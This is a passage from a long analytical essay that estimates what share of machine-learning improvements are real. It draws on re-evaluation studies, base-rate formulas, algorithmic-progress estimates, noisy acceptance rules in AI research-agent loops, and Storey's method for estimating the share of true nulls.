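| 10 optimisers | Generally faster than AdamW on models up to 520M parameters | 7 (70%) |
| 8 reasoning models built on R1-Distill | Robustly more accurate than R1-Distill | 1 (13%) |
| 7 reasoning models built on Qwen base models | Higher average score than the base model | 7 (100%) |
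| 5 newer GANs | Better average score than the non-saturating original on all four datasets | 1 (20%) |
| 12 newer metric-learning methods | Clearly better than the contrastive loss on at least two of three datasets | 6 (50%) |
| The same 12 | Clearly better on all three datasets | 0 |
| 12 neural recommenders | Clearly better than all the older methods on at least one dataset | 1 (8%) |
| 8 domain-generalisation algorithms | More than a point better than plain training on average | 0 |

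The metric-learning rows use the measure that Musgrave and colleagues prefer, which is based on how a model ranks all the nearest images. "Clearly better" means the two confidence intervals don't overlap.

An average of these figures would mean very little, because the survival rate depends so heavily on the standard. Three groups, with 82 methods in total, appear twice in the table, and their pooled survival rate is 33% under the looser standards and 7% under the stricter ones. The groups were also compared with different baselines. A metric-learning method had to beat one older loss, while a neural recommender had to beat every suitable baseline from a set of 13. Methods in a group usually share a baseline, so one lucky baseline run can make all of them look worse.

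Reproduction rates measure how often a paper's results can be obtained again, not how often its method is an improvement. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* (2020), Edward Raff describes trying to implement the algorithms in 255 papers without looking at the original code. He reproduced the results of 162, or 64%, and considers this a lower bound because specialists might have succeeded where he failed. But a paper can pass this test even if its new method was compared with a badly tuned baseline.

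### From published gains to tested ideas

Even an accurate survival rate describes only the gains that researchers published. Working back to all the ideas they tested requires some assumptions. Suppose that no intervention is harmful, that researchers publish every apparent gain and nothing else, and that the re-evaluation identifies the real gains without error. The survival rate, s, is then 1 minus the false share, with α* in place of α in the earlier formula:

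s = π₁ × power / [π₁ × power + (1 − π₁) × α*]

Dividing s by 1 − s removes the long denominator and leaves the ratio of real to false published gains. Rearranging that gives the odds that a tested idea is a real improvement:

π₁/(1 − π₁) = [s/(1 − s)] × (α*/power)

If the survival rate is 20% and the power is 0.8, the first factor is 0.2/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25. If the original comparisons were so lax that half of all worthless ideas passed (α* = 0.5), the odds are 0.156 and the base rate is about 14%. If the comparisons were fair and α* was 0.05, the odds are 0.0156 and the base rate is about 1.5%.

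Both answers fit because about one published gain in five is real in either case. If 1,000 ideas are tested at the higher base rate, 135 are real improvements, and 108 of those pass, along with 432 worthless ideas. At the lower base rate, 15 are real improvements, and 12 of those pass, along with 49 worthless ideas.

If most published gains are false, careless testing implies that good ideas were more common among those tried. Careful tests let few worthless ideas through, so most of the gains would be false only if good ideas were very rare. Careless tests produce many false gains even when good ideas are fairly common.

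The next table repeats the calculation for other survival rates, still with a power of 0.8. The last two columns are realistic, because in the earlier example of two identical optimisers, a worthless method passed about 19% of the time with equal tuning budgets and nearly half the time with unequal ones.

| Survival rate | Base rate if α* = 0.05 | Base rate if α* = 0.2 | Base rate if α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
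| 10% | 0.7% | 3% | 6% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 6% | 14% |
| 30% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| 70% | 13% | 37% | 59% |

The formula does set an upper limit on the base rate. Any test worth running passes real improvements at least as often as worthless changes, so α* can't exceed the power, which means the base rate can't exceed the survival rate. The base rate equals the survival rate only when the test can't distinguish real improvements from worthless changes, in which case the published gains are a random sample of everything tried.

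The formula still holds when some interventions are harmful, provided that α* is the average pass rate of everything that isn't an improvement. That average will usually be lower than the pass rate of changes with no effect, because a harmful change needs more luck to pass.

### Which fields and methods get a second look

The upper limit applies only if the survival rate is representative, and researchers don't choose what to retest at random. They have little reason to spend months on a field they trust. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched conference proceedings systematically to avoid picking examples by hand, but they chose the field because it already showed signs of trouble. Earlier studies had found that almost trivial methods could beat neural ones at recommending items within a single browsing session, and that traditional statistics mostly did better than machine learning at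 forecasting time series.

Liao and colleagues' review of 107 critical papers has the same limitation. It lists graph learning, few-shot classification, clinical prediction and 3D reconstruction among the fields where simple methods matched or beat complex ones. Each field is listed because someone found a problem there, so the list can't show what proportion of fields have one. The review also includes an exception. Random search had matched or beaten more elaborate ways of tuning hyperparameters in several studies, but Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings, did better in many cases in later competitions.

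A study's survival rate also depends on which ideas it tests. Zhao and colleagues say their set of Transformer changes is neither a census nor a random sample. They added four methods because normalisation and activation changes were under-represented compared with the 2021 study, and three of those four scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. Without the additions, the survival rate would fall from 6 in 19 (32%) to 3 in 15 (20%).

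Missing code makes the survival rate even more uncertain. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could test only 12 of the 26 recommender papers they found, and one method survived. The survival rate across all 26 would be 58% if all 14 untested methods were real improvements, and 4% if none were. Researchers who share working code may also be more careful than those who don't, in which case the untested methods would probably have done worse than the tested ones.

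### When a real gain fails the retest

A re-evaluation can miss real gains, just as the original experiment can. If it detects a fraction P of the real gains and wrongly confirms a fraction A of the false ones, the measured survival rate, r, is

r = s × P + (1 − s) × A

If P is 0.5, A is 0.05 and the measured survival rate is 20%, the true rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 33%. If the original tests had a power of 0.8, this correction would raise the estimated base rate from 1.5% to 3% when α* is 0.05, and from 14% to 24% when α* is 0.5. The correction is large, but the uncertainty about α* matters more.

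Zhao and colleagues may have missed some real gains in this way. At 1.2 billion parameters, a change had to raise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points to stand out from the noise, so a single run would miss a true gain of that size half the time. At 3 billion parameters, all seven of the promising changes that trained to completion beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The change with the largest lead, a combination of two standard components, had been within the noise at the smaller size. But all seven leads depend on a single run of the larger baseline, so if that run was unlucky, every lead is inflated.

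Some retests use an altered version of the original method. HyperConnections, one of the clear failures in the same study, widens the path that carries information between layers. Zhao and colleagues tested a reduced version because their codebase didn't support the part that mixes signals on the way into each layer, so the poor score is weak evidence about the full method. Raff's experience suggests that such problems are common. He wrote to 50 authors with questions about their papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only 1 of the other 24. Authors may be more willing to reply when their papers are sound, but some of the failures were probably due to missing details.

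A real gain can also disappear when the new baseline already includes something that does the same job. In the study by Narang and colleagues, GeGLU, which replaced the older function ReLU, was one of the four changes that did better on all five quality measures without extra parameters. Five years later, Zhao and colleagues compared GeGLU with a baseline that used the closely related SwiGLU, and GeGLU led by only 0.05 points, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

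Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They estimated how much computation each of several well-known improvements saves by itself. If the savings were independent, the improvements together would have made training 21.7 times as efficient as with an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 times.

Finally, a method may work only at a scale that the re-evaluation didn't reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9× to 29× as they lowered the target loss, which takes more computation to reach. A small retest would have greatly understated that advantage. A method can also fail at larger scale, as HybridNorm did when its training broke down on the larger models.

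### Failures that nobody published

Most of these problems suggest that the survival rate among published gains is higher than the re-evaluations found. But every row of the first table leaves out unpublished failures, which inflates a survival rate when it is read as the base rate for all ideas tried. The formula accounts for these failures only through assumed values of α* and the power. Counting them directly would take a complete log of everything a team tested.

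The methods that get re-evaluated are probably also better than the average published method. Zhao and colleagues left out changes that nobody had tested on a fairly large model, and Musgrave and colleagues gave priority to methods from recent conferences. Obscure papers, where a weak result is less likely to be noticed, hardly appear in these studies.

### Does steady progress mean that most ideas work?

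Machine learning has improved enormously, which seems hard to reconcile with a base rate of a few per cent. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation. Gundlach and colleagues report their estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times as efficient each year.

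Progress depends on how many ideas people test and how large the successes are, as well as on the share that succeed. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas a year, only 2% work, and each success makes training 5% more compute-efficient. If the field keeps all 20 and their effects multiply, training becomes 2.65 times as efficient in a year. The 980 failures take time and money, but they don't reduce this gain. Overlap between the successes would make it smaller, though researchers could make up for that by testing more ideas.

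The successes also seem to vary greatly in size. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced one component of a small modern Transformer at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. A few components made training about twice as efficient, while most contributed less than 1.5×. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and extrapolated the difference to the computing budgets of 2023:

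| Change | Estimated efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two innovations therefore account for 88% of the total. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the efficiency gains, because the gains multiply. If this is right, most of the progress since 2012 would have happened even if nearly every other idea had failed.

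The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The two innovations still provided most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends by 25% in either direction. They also admit that better settings might have improved the LSTM, which is the familiar problem of a weak baseline. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune an LSTM at one size.

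The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000. Better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, or many small improvements could explain the gap. Even if small improvements explained all of it, the two large innovations would still account for about 72% of the progress. The gap may not be real, because Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that the 22,000 estimate is about ten times too high.

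Measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, training larger and larger copies of the same Transformer produces an apparent gain of about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, but none when it is an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of inventions may therefore come from one invention, the Transformer, combined with growing budgets.

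*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has mostly favoured large models, but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. With flat budgets, they might have looked for different improvements and found more that help small models. That would change the explanation for why progress favoured large models, but it wouldn't raise the share of tested ideas that worked.

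An older view holds that progress comes from many small steps. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Grace's 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems, which found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. Grace warned that her estimates were probably optimistic, partly because people notice and measure the problems that are improving fastest. Re-evaluations have the opposite bias, since they tend to concentrate on fields where progress looks doubtful. Ho and colleagues likewise note that some areas of computing stagnate while others improve rapidly.

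Neither view shows how many ideas failed. Gundlach and colleagues tested components that the field had already adopted, so their results describe the size of successful improvements, not how often ideas succeed. Most of these components improved efficiency by less than 1.5×, while correcting a single badly chosen learning rate made AdamW about twice as fast. A tuning mistake in the baseline can therefore produce a larger apparent gain than most real improvements do, which makes the higher values of α* in the formula more plausible for language-model research.

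## How often do changes proposed by AI research agents help?

An AI research agent is a language model connected to software that lets it write code, run experiments and read the results. Many agents work in a loop, repeatedly proposing a change to the current version (the "incumbent") of a prompt, program or training recipe. The software scores each changed version on a fixed set of test items. If the changed version scores higher than the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Otherwise, the software discards it.

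An AI research agent's log includes failed proposals, so it can be used to count all the changes tried, a total missing from published papers. But the log isn't enough to determine how many changes really helped, because the scores are noisy and the agent reuses the same test items. Researchers also need to score both the accepted and rejected proposals on a second set of items that the agent never uses.

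### Most prompt rewrites make things worse

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied prompts that a language model repeatedly rewrote. Qwen models used the prompts to sort questions by the type of answer needed (TREC), sort bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solve school maths problems (GSM8K). Each task began with a one-sentence prompt, such as "Classify the question." In each round, a model read the current prompt and four mistakes made with it, then wrote four new versions. In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on 600 held-out items.

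The table shows results for the models that rewrote their own prompts. "Better" means more accurate than the incumbent on the held-out items.

| Model | Task | Better, first round | Better, later rounds | Average effect, later rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
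| Qwen2.5 7B | TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

In the 12 settings tested, which included repeats with other software and with a larger model as the proposer, 4–39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the setting. In every setting, later rewrites made results worse on average. Even when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 9–20% of later rewrites were improvements.

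The two highest figures are probably the least reliable. Each rewrite's measured effect has a standard error of 1.5–2 points, so a rewrite with no real effect can easily look slightly better or worse. For the 7B model on Banking77, the real differences between rewrites had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, so the 38% consists mostly of effects too small to matter. On GSM8K, the same prompt could give different answers to nearly a tenth of the problems when run again.

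A one-sentence prompt is also a weak baseline. With Qwen3.5 4B, the first round produced roughly all of the final gain. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent prompt that the same model had written in an earlier run. On TREC, 5% of rewrites then improved on the incumbent, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% improved on it, but only 5% gained more than 2 points, so the base rate there depends heavily on the smallest gain worth counting.

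### Why the rate falls as the baseline improves

In the main group of runs that Hu and Tang scored in full, half of the first-round rewrites beat the incumbent, compared with 16% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that gained more than 1.8 points, about one standard error, fell from 32% to 2.3%.

Some decline would occur even if the agent never got worse at proposing changes. Suppose every version, including the first, is an independent draw from the same range of quality. Any of them is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a new version beats the best of the previous k is

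1/(k + 1)

The predicted chance of beating the incumbent is 50% for the first proposal, which competes only with the starting version, 10% once k reaches 9, and 5% once k reaches 19. With four proposals per round, it would fall to about 2% in rounds 11 to 20. In those rounds, 1.7% of rewrites scored higher than the incumbent on the loop's own items. The close match is partly luck, since the same model predicts at most 50% for the first round and the actual share was 61%.

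Real proposals aren't independent draws, because the agent edits the current version instead of starting afresh. This can slow the decline if good changes build on one another, but it can also speed up the decline because a good prompt has more that an edit can break. In 4 of the 12 settings, however, later rewrites did better than first-round ones, though each first-round figure comes from only a few rewrites.

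With α = 0.05 and a power of 0.8, the false share rises from 12% to 73% as the base rate falls from 32% to 2.3%. A team that judged its agent by the first few rounds could therefore trust the later ones far too much. These figures assume that every other proposal has no effect. Harmful proposals pass less often, so the real false share would be lower.

### Changes to training code

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, used a similar loop to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that his system, autoresearch, ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, about 3% of the changes tested. He then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

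The test on a larger model is good evidence that the 20 changes help when used together, but not that each one helps. The result would look the same if three changes produced the whole speed-up and the other 17 did nothing. The 3% is the share of changes the loop kept, and the loop may have rejected real improvements that scored badly by chance.

Luck alone would probably not have produced 20 improvements if the software compared each new score with the incumbent's stored score. Then a change with no effect passes only by setting a new record, and records become rarer as the loop goes on. By the same 1/(k + 1) formula, 700 such changes would set about six records. If the software had instead retrained the incumbent for every comparison, about 350 of them would have passed, more than fifty times as many.

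The website Garry's List gives another count, from a session on a larger machine in which Karpathy's system kept 29 of 276 changes, or 11%. That session may overlap with the 700 experiments, so the two counts shouldn't be added together.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested ambitious ideas from Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on two tasks. The first was to train a small language model to a lower loss in 25 minutes. The second was to improve GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, on mathematics problems. Each model proposed 800 ideas for the first task and 500 for the second, and software ran them automatically.

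Si and colleagues report average and best scores, not the share of ideas that beat the baseline. They split each model's ideas into changes to settings and changes to the algorithm, which gives 12 groups across the two tasks. The average score was worse than the baseline in nine groups and only slightly better in the other three. On the mathematics task, for example, the baseline scored 48.0%, while each model's algorithmic ideas averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%.

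The average result doesn't reveal what share of ideas helped, because a few very bad results can outweigh many small gains. If 19 of 20 ideas lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.245 and the last one ended at 10, the average would be about 3.58, much worse than the baseline, even though 95% of the ideas helped. Still, most groups were worse than the baseline on average, despite much of each search consisting of variations on ideas that had already beaten it.

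The best ideas did much better. One raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%. On the other task, the best idea cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes when Si and colleagues ran it on the hardware used for a public speed competition. But both baselines left a lot of room for improvement. The best student in a Stanford course had reached 68.8% on the mathematics task, and the competition's record was 2.1 minutes. An agent that started from either of those results would probably have found far fewer improvements.

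Some good ideas may have failed because of bad code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% of the same ideas did when GPT-5 wrote the code. The share of ideas that help therefore depends on which model wrote the code and on whether ideas that never ran are counted.

Repeated ideas also distort the denominator of a success rate. Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas with higher scores. Its average score rose, but its best score didn't. By the end of training, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch for the language-model task were one of two simple changes, up from 51 at the start. A success rate calculated from such a batch mostly measures how well those two changes work.

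### How many of the kept changes are real?

A loop that accepts any higher score will also keep some harmful changes. Hu and Tang ran a second, pre-registered set of experiments, meaning that they fixed their hypotheses and design in advance. They repeated each of four combinations of model and task with eight seeds, and varied the number of items the loop used to choose between prompts. These are the totals for loops that kept any rewrite with a higher score:

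| Items used for selection | Rewrites kept | Harmful on held-out items | Harmful by at least 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69 | 19 (28%) | 13 (19%) |
| 64 | 111 | 34 (31%) | 19 (17%) |
| 256 | 150 | 49 (33%) | 17 (11%) |

Using more items reduced the share of seriously harmful rewrites but not the share of harmful ones overall. With more precise scores, the loops kept more than twice as many rewrites, and many of the extra ones had almost no effect. Even with 600 held-out items, it is uncertain whether such small effects are helpful or harmful.

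The size of the reported gains was less reliable than their direction. When Hu and Tang started from the competent prompts, loops with 16 items reported average gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but accuracy on the held-out items changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

Established tools can overstate their gains in the same way. When Hu and Tang started GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, from a strong program and gave it 16 validation items, it reported gains of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The score GEPA uses for selection is therefore not a reliable estimate of the real gain. This doesn't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

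*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted false improvements in a loop with far more test data. In each of 200 rounds, a Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest types from maps. The loop scored the changes on 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and Sun and colleagues checked every accepted change on another 50,000. They compared eight methods for deciding which changes to accept, with 30 seeds each. The table shows five of these methods with 2,000 examples, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

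| Method | Changes kept per run | Kept changes that were not improvements | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if better than the incumbent | 13.0 | 19% | 7.04 |
| Elite, a population-based search | 14.3 | 21% | 6.72 |
| Separate significance test for each change | 6.4 | 2% | 6.45 |
| Bonferroni correction for all possible tests | 1.3 | 0% | 2.35 |
| REUSE, the new method | 3.2 | 0% | 7.02 |

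Sun and colleagues attribute the first rule to a recent Anthropic project on automated alignment researchers. About four in five of the changes kept under this rule were real. But each run tested up to 1,600 changes, and only about 10 or 11 (less than 1%) were both kept and real. The share of tested changes that would have helped was probably higher, because the loop could keep only one change per round even when several were improvements.

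With 10,000 examples, the false share for the best-of-eight rule was still 17%. More data makes each test more precise, but it also allows smaller gains to pass, and an agent that has already made the easy improvements mostly proposes changes with small effects. Some of these changes may also be misclassified, because if two versions disagree on 5% of examples, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about 0.1 points even with 50,000 examples.

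Test results can change even when the model does not. *Phantom Gains* tested the same untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with settings that should always select the most likely answer. The second time, the model solved 6 problems it had missed and missed 9 it had solved. Most such differences arose because processing many requests together slightly alters the model's calculations. When *Phantom Gains* sent the requests one at a time in a further test, 4 problems switched between solved and missed, down from 16.

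These figures count problems, not proposed changes, so they don't give the share of changes that are false improvements. They do show how much noise there is in the scores a loop compares. If 15 answers out of 200 change at random, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. A rule that accepts any higher score would then accept an unchanged model about half the time.

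Rare successes are even easier to misread. *Phantom Gains* gave an untrained model 128 attempts at each problem in a harder set, and the model failed every attempt at 25 of the problems. Given another 128 attempts at each, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once. Someone who had trained the model between the two rounds could have claimed that it had learned to solve 28% of the problems it couldn't solve before.

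### A good program or a good idea?

Even a real improvement may depend on one particular program, so another implementation of the same idea may help little. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Implementation Lottery*, using 18 classification tasks and four ideas for each, such as filtering out uninformative features. AI agents wrote five programs for every idea. Ning and colleagues chose the idea whose five programs had the highest average score and kept the best of those programs. They then compared it with 12 new programs for the same idea.

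They did this with two kinds of agent. One had a small, fixed number of calls to a language model, and the other worked more freely in a coding session. These are the average gains over the baseline, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Measurement | Restricted agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |
| Selected program, on the final test data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
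| Fresh programs for the same idea, on the final test data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The second row shows the gain to expect from reusing the selected program, and the third shows the gain to expect from reading about the idea and implementing it again. The gain in the first row is larger than the gain in the third by about 0.6 points for the restricted agent and 1.1 for the freer one. Part of the drop between the first two rows may be because the final test used slightly more training data.

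If Ning and colleagues always adopted one of the four ideas, new programs for the chosen idea did worse than the baseline on 6 of the 18 tasks with the restricted agent and 4 with the freer one. With the option to keep the baseline, those numbers fell to 3 and 2, but an idea that would have helped was rejected on 5 tasks with the restricted agent and 3 with the freer one.

Running more seeds would rarely have revealed how much the results depended on the implementation. Between 69% and 83% of the programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds, while different programs for the same idea typically differed by about a percentage point. A team that runs its best program a hundred times can become very confident about that program but learn almost nothing about how well the idea works in other code. The Transformer and reinforcement-learning re-evaluations also found that results depended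 on the codebase, but the comparison is cleaner here because the agents wrote all the code from a fixed description.

The experiment shows that the gap between selected and fresh programs can be large, but it doesn't show that large gaps are typical. The average gap is uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.08 to 0.82 points for the restricted agent and 0.05 to 1.12 for the freer one. On the median task, the gap is only about 0.03 points. The average for fresh programs also includes a penalty for code that failed to run, so it partly measures how reliably the agents write working code. When Ning and colleagues considered only programs that a language model had judged faithful to the idea, a single task accounted for 97% of the freer agent's gap.

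### Do stricter rules help?

The obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence before keeping a change. *PACE* (2026) does this with a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with one unit of money and ignores items on which the old and new versions get the same result. In the variant that Hu and Tang describe, it bets half its money on the new version for each remaining item. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The loop accepts the change if the total reaches 20.

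If the new version is no better, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often someone checks the total, so the loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* reports no false acceptances at any of the error levels or test sizes it tried. A version that also tried to limit the share of accepted changes that were false over the whole run was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement.

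The guarantee applies to one change chosen without reference to the test items. But a loop picks the best of several candidates, and the agent designs later ones in response to earlier results on the same items. To account for this, REUSE shows the agent only which change, if any, the loop accepted. The agent can then learn about the test items only from the sequence of decisions, and REUSE divides its error budget among all the sequences that could have occurred.

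That division makes the standard extremely strict. If three changes have been accepted by round 100, there are about 80 million possible histories, each with eight candidates to test. An overall error limit of 5% then leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each comparison. If two versions disagree on 10% of examples, a gain must be at least about 6 points with 2,000 examples, or 2.7 points with 10,000, for REUSE to detect it reliably at that limit, according to Sun and colleagues' formula.

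REUSE still ended at almost the same accuracy as the best-of-eight rule in the forest experiment, because a few large changes provided nearly all the progress. It kept about three changes per run, worth 2.2 points each on average, while the other rule kept 13, worth about half a point each. The false improvements did little harm for someone who only wants a more accurate program, but they matter more to someone who wants to know which changes work or has to deal with the complexity or side effects of each change. The result covers one task and comes from REUSE's inventors.

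Hu and Tang tested other strict rules in complete runs and found no benefit. The next table pools their four combinations of model and task, with 16 items used for selection, and shows average gains calculated from the published results for each combination.

| Rule | Rewrites kept | Harmful | Average final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best rewrite if it scores higher | 69 | 19 | 7.2 |
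| Require significance at the 5% level | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Choose on half the items, confirm on the other half | 31 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Use effect sizes from a pilot study to set the threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 |

The significance test rejected almost every change, good or bad, because 16 items rarely provide enough evidence. On TREC, it missed 7.4 points of gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. The other two rules did slightly worse than keeping whichever version scored higher, though those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.19 for the confirmation rule and 0.06 for the pilot-study rule).

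The pilot-study rule had looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, keeping the higher score lost an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the pilot-study rule gained 0.28. The pilot-study rule did better mainly because it accepted only 8% of rewrites, compared with 44% for the other rule. The share of accepted rewrites that were harmful was nearly the same under both rules, at 59% and 58%.

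This advantage may have disappeared in complete runs because a loop becomes stricter on its own. The incumbent was selected partly because of lucky results on the selection items. If the loop keeps using the same items, that luck stays in the incumbent's score, and a new version has to beat the inflated score. After 11 to 20 rounds with 16 items, the incumbent's score was inflated by 13.6 points on average. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It blocks many harmful changes, but it may also block real gains.

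To remove the inflation, they drew new items in every round. In one setting with three seeds, the loops then kept 33 rewrites instead of 16, and the share of kept rewrites that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%. The final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. The rise in the harmful share could easily be chance, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from. Still, the result suggests that new items alone won't fix a loop that accepts any higher score when most of its proposals are harmful.

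Increasing the number of items used for selection from 16 to 256 raised the final gain on TREC by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger, but had no clear effect on GSM8K. The larger set requires 16 times as many evaluations per candidate. When the total budget stayed the same, GEPA gained nothing from the larger set, because the smaller one let it try about ten times as many candidates.

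## How can the share of true nulls be estimated from test results?

Hu and Tang scored every candidate prompt rewrite on held-out items, but noise in such scores often hides whether a particular change does anything. With a large batch of results, statisticians can still estimate how many of the changes are true nulls, even if they can't tell which ones.

### Counting the large p-values

If an intervention has no effect (a true null) and the test is accurate, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About 5% of true nulls get a p-value below 0.05, and another 5% between 0.90 and 0.95. The p-values of real improvements cluster near 0, so nearly all the large p-values should come from true nulls. *A direct approach to false discovery rates* (Storey, 2002) uses this observation to estimate the share of true nulls.

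The first step is to choose a cut-off λ, such as 0.5. A fraction 1 − λ of the true nulls should have p-values above it. If there are m tests, the expected number above λ is therefore about π₀m(1 − λ). Setting this equal to the number actually observed and solving for π₀ gives

estimated π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (m(1 − λ))

Suppose a team tests 500 interventions and 210 of the p-values exceed 0.5. If those 210 all belong to true nulls, about 210 more true nulls should have p-values below 0.5. That makes about 420 true nulls, or 84% of the interventions. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a null share of about 75% to 93%. With only 100 tests, that range would extend about 19 points either way.

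The estimate also gives the share of significant results that are false positives, without a guess about power. If 60 of the 500 p-values are below 0.05, about 21 of them (5% of the estimated 420 true nulls) should be false positives, or 35%.

Storey checked the method by simulating 1,000 one-sided tests in which every real effect was two standard errors in size. With λ at 0.5, the average estimate was 80.9% when the true null share was 80%, and 14.1% when it was 10%. The estimates are too high because a few real effects produce p-values above λ by chance. Raising λ reduces this bias but leaves fewer p-values to count, so a high λ works best for large batches of tests.

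### When the count is misleading

Storey's method relies on accurate p-values, independent tests and real effects large enough to produce small p-values. The next table shows the expected estimate at λ = 0.5 when one of these conditions fails or some interventions are harmful.

| Situation | True null share | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% clearly help and 30% clearly harm, one-sided tests | 60% | 120% |
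| Noise is 1.5 times what the team assumed, two-sided tests | 100% | 69% |
| All share one baseline run that scored one standard deviation too low, one-sided tests | 100% | 32% |
| Every intervention helps, but only by 0.2 standard errors, one-sided tests | 0% | 84% |

The estimate in the first row is too high because of the harmful interventions. In a one-sided test, a clearly harmful intervention gets a p-value near 1, so the method counts it as two true nulls. Some researchers deliberately treat harmful and useless changes alike. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), for example, tests AI systems that analyse product experiments, and defines the null hypothesis as an effect of zero or less. The estimate is too high even under that definition, because only 90% of the interventions in this row fail to help.

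Two-sided tests solve the problem because clear harms also get small p-values. Out of 500 interventions, 300 would be true nulls, and 150 of those would have two-sided p-values above 0.5. Doubling 150 gives 300, the correct 60%. The team can then divide the other 200 into helpful and harmful interventions by counting how many of the 500 scored above the baseline (200) and below it (300). True nulls split evenly, so the harmful interventions must outnumber the helpful ones by 100, which makes 150 harmful and 50 helpful.

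The second row concerns miscalibrated p-values. A team that measures the noise between seeds but ignores the noise from tuning will get too many small p-values, so true nulls will look like real effects. Stopping an experiment when the result looks favourable has a similar effect. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated an experimenter who checked the result after every observation, up to 5,000 per group, and stopped as soon as p fell below 0.05. About 30% of changes with no effect passed. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), Berman, Pekelis and colleagues found that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. They estimate that this raised the false share from 33% to 40% in the affected experiments.

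A shared baseline makes the tests dependent. If the baseline's only run scored one standard deviation too low, 84% of interventions with no effect would beat it, and only 16% would have p-values above 0.5. Running the baseline with more seeds fixes this but doesn't correct for unequal tuning.

The last row gives the same 84% as the original example, although none of the interventions is a true null in the strict sense, because with effects this small about 210 of the 500 p-values would still exceed 0.5. The smallest p-values help to distinguish this case from one in which 420 interventions do nothing and 80 have large benefits. About 100 interventions would pass at the 5% level in that case, compared with about 37 if all 500 had tiny benefits. For a team that treats negligible gains as true nulls, the right answer when all 500 benefits are tiny is 100%, so 84% is too low.

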